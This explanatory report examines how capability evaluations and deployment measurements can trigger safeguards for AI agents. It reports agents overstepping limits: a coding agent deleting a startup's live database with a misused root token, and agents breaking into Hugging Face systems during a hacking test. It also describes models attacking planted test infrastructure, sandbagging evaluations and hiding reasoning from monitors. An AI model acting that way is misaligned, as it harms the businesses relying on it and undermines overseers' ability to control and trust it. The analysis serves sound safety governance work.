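# Deployment indicators and capability evaluations as triggers for responses to AI agent risk

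## What a trigger is and what it can measure

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human direction. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes today's agents as large language models with tools for reading and changing things outside themselves, such as company file systems and websites. Because an agent can damage the things it changes, its developer, the companies that use it and the governments that oversee both need a way to decide when it requires stronger safeguards. One way is to set a trigger in advance, which is a rule that defines what to measure, what level matters and what response follows when the measurement reaches that level. The evidence can come from tests of what agents can do or from their use in the world, where some agents have already done damage.

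One example comes from PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of a system kept for testing). The agent misused a root API token, a credential with full authority over an account, and deleted the company's live database, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Railway, the cloud provider, let the command that deleted the database erase the backups too, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The data loss was temporary, as Wicho (2026) noted in *Cruce de cables*. The press reports rely on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who had an obvious interest in who was blamed.

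### The parts of a trigger

Relief agencies have triggers that are easier to take apart than any in AI. Alcayna, Kellerhaus and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating anticipatory action in disease outbreak preparedness and response*, describe one that the Mozambican Red Cross keeps for cyclones. The indicator is wind speed at landfall, as the national meteorological institute forecasts it 72 hours ahead. The threshold is 120 km/h. A storm of that strength comes about once in five years and is likely to do serious damage to water and sanitation systems. The response is to retrain volunteers in water purification and hand out buckets, soap and purification tablets before cholera can spread. The actor is the Red Cross itself, which has three days to do it. Such schemes work best when everyone involved agrees in advance on the actions, the role of each party and the threshold that releases the money,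 according to Anticipation Hub's *What Is Anticipatory Action?*

In *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action*, Bajrai and Azhar (2026) define a trigger as the agreed rule for deciding when evidence has reached a level that justifies a specified action, rather than as the weather event itself. By that standard, an alarming test result is not a trigger until somebody has agreed what follows from it.

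In AI, triggers usually take the form of if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must delay deployment or development until mitigations Y are in place. The main example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a model whose advice could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. Several companies have adopted such commitments in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that tie capability thresholds to safeguards.

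*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) bases the choice of thresholds on a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues derive two thresholds from this tolerance, one on an indicator of risk and the other on an indicator of how well the safeguards work. Any two of these three quantities determine the third. In their hypothetical example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must maintain a defined level of security to keep the chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They concede that nobody can yet establish such numerical links with much confidence.

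Real thresholds tend to be vaguer. Phrases like "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The responses can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, found that one developer promised "rigorous security protocols" without defining "rigorous". No body has published a universally accepted set of thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

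The part of a trigger most easily left out is who must respond. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a government has to decide in advance which body will respond when a threshold is crossed, and make sure it has the legal powers, money and skills to do so. The paper imagines an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers, and asks who would detect it today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers could stop it. The much smaller accident at PocketOS raises the same difficulty. Anthropic could have tested the model further or changed it. Cursor's developer could have made the agent ask a person before deleting anything. Railway could have stored the backups where a command that deletes the original could not delete them too, and PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent. A rule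 that did not assign the job to any of them would have let each assume that another was responsible.

### Capability, deployment and incidents

The evidence behind a trigger can be a tested capability, a fact about deployment or a record of incidents.

A capability evaluation tests what a model or agent can do, usually under controlled conditions before release. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes capabilities, the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, from propensities, the behaviours it tends to show in actual use. PocketOS would have learned nothing new from testing whether its agent could delete a database, because any agent that can manage a database can also delete one. The risk depended on whether the agent was inclined to delete the database without asking, and whether anything would stop it.

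Deployment indicators measure how many agents are in use, how long they run, what field they work in and what permissions they have. The *Playbook* recommends acting on three such indicators: deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the combination of a use and a setting, so an AI system that transliterates old documents for an army has a different context from one that helps the same army choose targets. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, and permissions are its authorisations to use them. At PocketOS, Railway's interface was an affordance and the token was a permission. These indicators are practical to track because a company can quickly find out which credentials its agents hold, whereas researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level.

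Outsiders can observe some deployment indicators. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, counted 177,436 publicly listed agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and separated those that only read or analyse data from those that act, by editing files or sending emails. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads of the servers that provide them. These shares are good evidence about where to look for accidents like the one at PocketOS, but download counts don't show what permissions an agent then receives. Usage telemetry, the records that a company's systems collect automatically, can come closer to showing this.

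Measurements of autonomy and capability are easy to confuse. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without its user, and capability is how well it performs on tests, but most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A good score on these benchmarks shows how much independence an agent could handle, but not how much anyone has given it.

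An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or acted outside its authority. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classified the case as an incident because the harm had happened and was not merely possible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another agent that had access to a production server and deleted a finished season. Campos and colleagues suggest incident thresholds as a backstop in case the analysis before release was too optimistic. For instance, a significant number of real cyberattacks caused by language models could trigger new safeguards.

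Evidence usually comes first from tests before release, then from measurements of use as customers adopt the agent, and last from incidents. The sequence can start again if a deployed agent acquires new tools or responsibilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the problem that the agent's old evaluation is then incomplete. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approval of an agent therefore cannot be a one-time decision.

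Most effort so far has gone into evidence about capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that companies that had defined which systems were too risky to release had done so in terms of capability. Newer guidance written specifically for agents also neglects deployment. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) compares a list of indicators with the actions recommended in a risk profile for agents from the University of California, Berkeley. The profile includes an action that matches capability evaluation but none that matches "Deployment Reach".

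### Hazard and exposure

A hazard is the harm a thing could do, whether or not anyone is in contact with it. Exposure is how many people or systems the hazard reaches, how often and how deeply. The pair comes from the study of disasters, where exposure means the people, housing and infrastructure located in hazard-prone areas, in the definition of PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*. An earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard with almost no exposure. (The word has another use in AI policy. In OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, an "AI hazard" is a potential danger, as opposed to an actual harm.)

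*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk in agents' actions, similarly separates intensity from scale. If an agent leaks a set of passwords to a thousand people instead of one, the scale is larger but the intensity is the same.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, puts both into one formula, meant for the models that developers run inside their own companies:

ECAR = C × A × R

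ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a misaligned model could spread. It is the product of C, A and R. C is the computing power used in training, a rough stand-in for capability. A is autonomy and R is reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the sector. For example, a hypothetical model with C at 100 and A at 0.8 scores 0.8 in a sealed test environment where R is 0.01. If the same model is connected to half of what the most widely deployed model can affect, R rises to 0.5 and the score rises to 40. Because the three values are multiplied, a very capable model with no reach scores zero, as if it were safe. Reach can grow quickly once engineers connect a model to other systems, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for any model above a capability threshold.

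The agent at PocketOS scores high or low depending on the indicator. Its capability was high, since it ran on Anthropic's flagship model. Its reach was tiny, limited to one startup and its customers. Its permissions were close to the maximum, because the token covered both the live database and the backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* traces the start of the failure to the agent's production-level access. A trigger based on the number of affected businesses would not have fired, but one based on an agent's power to delete live data would have. The same model in a sealed environment, without the token, would have had the same test score but could not have touched the database.

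### Lead time, false alarms and misses

Lead time is the time between a trigger firing and the harm it is meant to prevent. Forecasters count it from when they issue the forecast, as in Diakonie Katastrophenhilfe's *Anticipatory Action Guide*. In the PocketOS incident, lead time would have varied widely with the indicator. Tests before release would have come earliest. A trigger on permissions would have fired as soon as the token came within the agent's reach. A trigger on the deletion itself would have left at most nine seconds, enough for software to block a command but hardly enough for a person to read an alert. An incident report comes too late for the victim but may give other companies ample lead time.

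Early signals tend to be less certain. Alcayna and colleagues find that for epidemics, counts of actual cases give the most certain evidence, while forecasts give more time to respond. They favour phased triggers, with low-cost measures at the first signs and targeted measures once cases appear. A United Nations scheme against cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo can release money after either an abnormal number of cases or deaths over three weeks or an event, such as a flood, that raises the risk. The scheme was triggered twice in 2023, both times by case numbers.

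A trigger can fire when the expected harm does not follow (a false alarm), or fail to fire before harm occurs (a miss). Bajrai and Azhar write that false alarms waste money, divert staff and reduce confidence in later warnings. A rule that took live credentials away from every coding agent in April 2026 would have saved PocketOS's database, but it would also have interrupted many agents that were never going to delete anything. The weapons threshold in the Carnegie example would have missed the PocketOS deletion, because deleting a database takes no rare skill. This is not a flaw in the threshold, which was designed for a different harm, but a developer could keep every commitment of that kind and still have its model delete a customer's records.

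False alarms are also hard to recognise. If PocketOS had withdrawn the token on 23 April, nothing would have happened the next day, and the precaution would have looked unnecessary.

### What a trigger can set off

The mildest response is to learn more by testing the agent again or bringing in an independent evaluator. The next is for the developer to report to its board, a regulator or both. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that a project must report and those that would make it pause. The Carnegie Endowment describes a related approach, in which safeguards are required when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present.

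Tighter permissions leave the agent in use but limit what it can access. *The Loss of Control Playbook* says to grant only the permissions a task strictly requires, which at PocketOS would have meant a token that worked only in the staging environment. Mehta would also isolate agents from networks and cap the speed of deployment. Limits on release go further. A developer can withhold a model from some users or uses. An operator can roll back a change or send the agent's decisions to a human reviewer, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) includes both among the decisions that evaluation results should inform. The strictest response is to pause development, which Campos and colleagues would do whenever the developer cannot meet the required level of safeguards.

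These responses do not all need the same evidence. Bajrai and Azhar hold that measures that are easy to carry out and reverse can begin on weak evidence, while burdensome or disruptive ones need more. Replacing a token is quick, and the company can reverse it if the agent turns out to need the access. A pause may cause a developer to fall behind its rivals, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that developers tend to abandon voluntary restraint under commercial pressure when nobody verifies and enforces it. They add that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can also block action. Such disagreement is presumably more tempting when the response is more burdensome.

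The question is which evidence should set off which response, and who should act. For PocketOS the answer is easy, at least in hindsight. The token alone was reason enough to act, the remedy took little effort, and the company could have applied it without asking anyone. The question is much harder when the evidence is a test score, the harm has never happened, and the only party able to respond is the developer, which stands to lose by responding.

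## How capability evaluations trigger safeguards

AI developers wrote the first capability triggers themselves, for their own models. Anthropic published a frontier safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The companies use different terms but much the same procedure. The developer works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what capability that would require, tests for the capability, judges the results, and adds safeguards if the model has or might have it.

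### Threat models and thresholds

A threat model describes how a capability could lead to harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if there is a plausible threat model for harm on that scale, if tests can measure the capability, if nobody could have done the same harm with the tools of 2021, and if the damage would be immediate or irreversible. The capabilities that meet these conditions are in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

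OpenAI's framework has a threshold for each of two cybersecurity dangers. The first is that AI could automate familiar kinds of attack until their volume upsets the balance between attackers and defenders. The second, more serious danger is that AI could let a single actor break into military or industrial systems through previously unknown flaws.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
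|---|---|---|
| High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits without human help; or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

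A hardened target is one its owners have strengthened against attack. Neither definition contains a number, so someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how strong a target's defenses must be to count as hardened. High mainly governs deployment, while Critical applies even to a model that OpenAI never intends to release, because a model that capable could do damage from inside the company.

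Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last, and a model that crossed a capability threshold had to move up a level. The company activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, chiefly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, stopped defining future levels and specifies safeguards only for the next threshold. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model with access to sensitive assets, and automated AI research. It has no threshold for hacking, so the capability that triggered OpenAI's most serious response would not by itself have crossed a threshold at Anthropic. Later versions, which had reached 3.3 by 26 May 2026, clarified the research threshold, revised the one for novel chemical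 and biological weapons, and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, request outside review of the company's risk reports.

Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

Companies can set different thresholds for the same risk. One version of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Although the baselines differ, AI would probably reach Anthropic's twofold acceleration before OpenAI's fivefold one.

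### Getting a model's best performance

Thresholds like these are useful only once someone turns them into tasks. Some tasks are single problems that a computer can mark, and others are longer simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must get through without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. The institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps gives an earlier warning than a pass or fail result, because the average can rise well before any model finishes.

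Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, for instance with better instructions, more tools or more computing time. The institute plots progress through the range against the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) used in the attempt, up to 100 million. A tester who stops at 10 million may underestimate what the model could do for an attacker who uses more. Testers of dangerous skills also switch off the safeguards where they can, because they learn little about a model's ability when it refuses.

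Developers do not always try hard enough to elicit a model's capabilities. In October 2024, Anthropic conceded in its public log of policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. It also began testing every six months instead of every three to avoid rushed elicitation, though this leaves models longer between checks.

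People decide whether a high score triggers safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff prepare one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and may recommend approval, further tests or stronger protection. The company's leadership, which also runs the business that safeguards would interrupt, then makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

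### The Astra determination

In February 2026, OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Six months later, it was developing a stronger model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI was still testing then, and had a few days of test results and some expert assessments.

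This was enough for the company to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It began restricting the model's access to networks and tools and strengthening protection of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also set up monitoring for all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

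A security incident, rather than the finding about Astra, led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks that summer. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the finding about Astra brought the strictest security requirements for work on the model. It also extended monitoring to all of the model's use with tools, where the existing rule covered only training and evaluations. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August because they did not meet the new requirements. An assessment of capability triggers based on this episode should count these measures but exclude the two-week pause.

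By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In expert-led tests it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

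One browser and one operating system do not clearly count as "many" critical systems, and OpenAI reached its verdict by weighing all the evidence together. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reported that success on the hard challenges in its tests with real software and hardware rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

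Because of its conclusion, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities at first, with a programme for defenders to follow. It also trained the model to refuse more. On a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. In public use, automated monitors would check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looked unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these monitors could also halt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections.

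The framework requires a halt for a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but this rule was hardly tested. In August, when the Critical level was only a possibility, OpenAI paused part of the work and continued the rest. It later announced in a single post that the threshold had been crossed and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Perhaps an early warning should work this way, since OpenAI spent the intervening weeks strengthening the safeguards. But outsiders cannot tell whether a Critical finding would have stopped OpenAI if the safeguards had not been ready.

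The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided independent support on 1 December. Zero Energy is a range with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of $168 and 15.4 hours per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

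The institute said its results supported the Critical rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that they bear on the second half of the definition, which concerns carrying out a new attack from a high-level goal. The results filled a gap, because the evidence OpenAI published in September had mostly concerned the first half. They leave open how the models would perform against active defenders, since the simulated company had no security staff. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

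The rating was already Critical, the top of OpenAI's scale, so the December finding could not raise it. The finding's visible effect was outside the company, where Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

The main advantage of a capability trigger is that it can prompt safeguards before a model's release. OpenAI began to tighten its controls on GPT-6 Astra 27 days before the public could use the model, so measurements of public use could not have prompted the change. But testing can itself be dangerous because the model has to run, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Outside confirmation can also be slow to reach the public. The institute published its results for Astra 89 days after the release.

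### When tests cannot rule danger out

OpenAI's statement in August that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability reflects a newer way of using tests. Developers wrote the first frameworks on the assumption that they could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that this was much harder than it had expected. Some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it.

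Anthropic gives biology as an example of what it calls the "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick, easy tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either, presumably because knowing biology is not enough to make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

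Anthropic had similar trouble with AI research. One of its old thresholds was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

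Tests can also become too easy as models improve. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. When a model solves a range on every run, the result can show that the model has reached a certain level, but not how far it exceeds that level. Thesis9 quotes the institute's description of the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". The failures are also hard to interpret, since the institute acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

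Developers have responded by reversing the burden of proof, so that safeguards are required whenever a developer cannot show that a model falls below the threshold. If developers waited for proof of danger, the model might be in use without the safeguards until the slowest study was finished. OpenAI acted on this principle in August, and Anthropic has done so in its ambiguous cases. The principle makes sense where an unnecessary safeguard wastes some money and causes some friction, but a missing one could lead to thousands of deaths. It also guarantees more false alarms, which become harder to accept as the safeguards become more expensive.

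A precautionary trigger also has a political drawback. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. A developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous can still protect it, but Anthropic admits that such a developer has a weak case for asking others to do the same.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation results are less certain if a model can tell a test from real work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The model might behave better than usual, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which is known as sandbagging. Neither behavior can produce a skill the model lacks, so GPT-6.2 Astra had the skills to get through Zero Energy, whatever it took the exercise to be. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore considerably weakens evidence that it is safe, but has little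 effect on evidence that it is dangerous.

In a safety test after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut, which was to attack the equipment running the test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that at maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but the test covered only two planted targets, and OpenAI cautions that a score of zero does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in the real world. In a revision six days after the release, the company added that readers should weigh the absence of failures in its alignment tests against its findings on evaluation awareness.

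The evidence on sandbagging is more direct, though it comes from an artificial situation. OpenAI reported at Astra's release that the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. These results are not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted, and in other tests it broke fewer rules than Sol.

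The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to respond to sandbagging either by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could do if it tried. Assuming an upper bound is another case of being unable to rule out danger, and the bound would presumably have to rise as models get better at concealing their abilities.

### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

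A developer has an incentive to interpret ambiguous evaluation results as showing less risk when the safeguards they could trigger are expensive. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, report that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, a model that crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed, which could have misled outsiders about the risk.

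An escape clause in Anthropic's old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had reached one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund argue that a company relying on such a clause would be tempted to claim that its own model added little to the danger, even when it added a lot.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, which Anthropic no longer promises to provide on its own. The company also dropped its implied commitment to pause when it could not keep risks acceptable, although version 3.1 makes clear that it can still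 choose to pause. In exchange, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The company can acknowledge in a Risk Report that the risk is too high and still go ahead.

A company that loses little by declaring a threshold crossed should be more candid about its models, and governments could use what it discloses. But if the declaration doesn't require any response, the threshold is closer to a measurement than a trigger. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still expect a report of unacceptable risk to provoke less reaction than a pause would have. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that its reports are independently reviewed only under narrow conditions.

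OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence that companies will sometimes report that a model has crossed a threshold even when doing so triggers demanding requirements. OpenAI declared the model Critical even though its framework called for a halt after that finding, and it accepted burdens such as monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. However, it already had safeguards that it considered good enough, and it released the model two days later. The declaration would have been much harder to make if OpenAI had lacked adequate safeguards and a competitor had been about to launch. Even then, the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

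## How the use of agents is measured

Most information about how agents are used comes from the companies that run the models, because every request an agent sends to a hosted model can leave a record with the company. Those records could be used directly to check whether a deployment trigger has been met. But they also contain medical questions, business plans and private source code, and people send millions of messages a day, so employees could not read them all even if customers agreed. Several developers have therefore built systems that turn the records into statistics without anyone reading them.

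### From conversations to statistics

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the best documented of these systems, which Anthropic built to study the use of its Claude models and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. An analysis starts with a random sample of conversations. Anthropic has sometimes drawn these directly, which gives each the same weight, and sometimes drawn the model's replies at random and then taken the conversations they came from, which gives long conversations more weight. The choice matters for measuring the use of agents because one long session can contain hundreds of steps.

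A model then answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and is instructed to leave out anything private. Ordinary code records simpler facts, such as the number of turns. Next, the system converts each short answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups answers whose numbers are close together. Requests for help with the same kind of database problem should end up in the same group even if they are worded differently.

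Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and description, again without private details. Another model checks these descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information. The analyst sees a map or tree of the titled groups, with their sizes and breakdowns by features such as language, but is not shown the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so a developer could afford to check a trigger every week.

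Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, and 84% in a second set about harmful subjects. But identifying topics is easier than measuring how often something happens. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups. A trigger tied to the size of a group could therefore fire because the algorithm grouped conversations differently that week. The appendix also warns that descriptions tend to overstate harm. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and a "nothing notable" option for questions about problems.

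### What the privacy protections cover

In a test on 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the raw text, about 1.5% of the first summaries, and none of the final descriptions. The judge was also a model, though it had correctly classified 98% of a separate set of examples.

These protections apply when Anthropic uses Clio for research. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic used Clio for safety in October 2024, when Claude first gained the ability to operate a computer, to look for harms that its testers had not foreseen. The research version would be poorly suited to this, because the minimum group sizes that protect the privacy of someone with an unusual illness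 would also hide unusual misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

The privacy protections are not guaranteed to work, either. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data that Anthropic had prepared for release, and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private facts from invented medical chats in a local copy of Clio, and they argue that the Imperial audit did not rule out such an attack. Anthropic considers attacks of this general kind possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward.

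Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The idea is to add enough random noise that the published results would look almost the same whether or not any one conversation was in the data. A method M has this property if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the first part of the bound fails. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, including one conversation can make any result at most about 4% more likely.

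*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a Google counterpart to Clio built on this principle. It adds noise when it places the centres of the groups and again when it counts their members. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts too. The model that writes the final description receives only the most frequent keywords, so it cannot repeat private details from the conversations. The total ε for the procedure is the sum of the ε values of the three noisy steps.

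The privacy guarantee makes the results less detailed. At the loosest privacy setting Liu and colleagues tested, Urania recovered 72% of the topics that a simplified, non-private version of Clio found. At the strictest, it recovered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. They suspect that some types of conversation disappear systematically, but could not tell which. The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so it gives weaker protection to someone who works with an agent every day.

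Even so, the method works at scale. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini, keeping the total ε for all their statistics at or below 0.04. They studied image editing, but a developer could ask the same kind of yes-or-no questions about agents. The noise should have little effect on common quantities, such as the share of sessions in which an agent runs without approval, but it would probably hide a handful of agents with access to hospital systems.

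### How long agents work and who approves

The most detailed public measurements of agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026. It draws on records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and from the company's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so it analysed the API data by tool call, meaning each action an agent takes through its tools.

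Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

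That rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so better models cannot fully explain it. Anthropic thinks experienced users came to trust the agent with more ambitious tasks and the product itself improved. It sees a deployment overhang, meaning agents could handle more autonomy than people give them.

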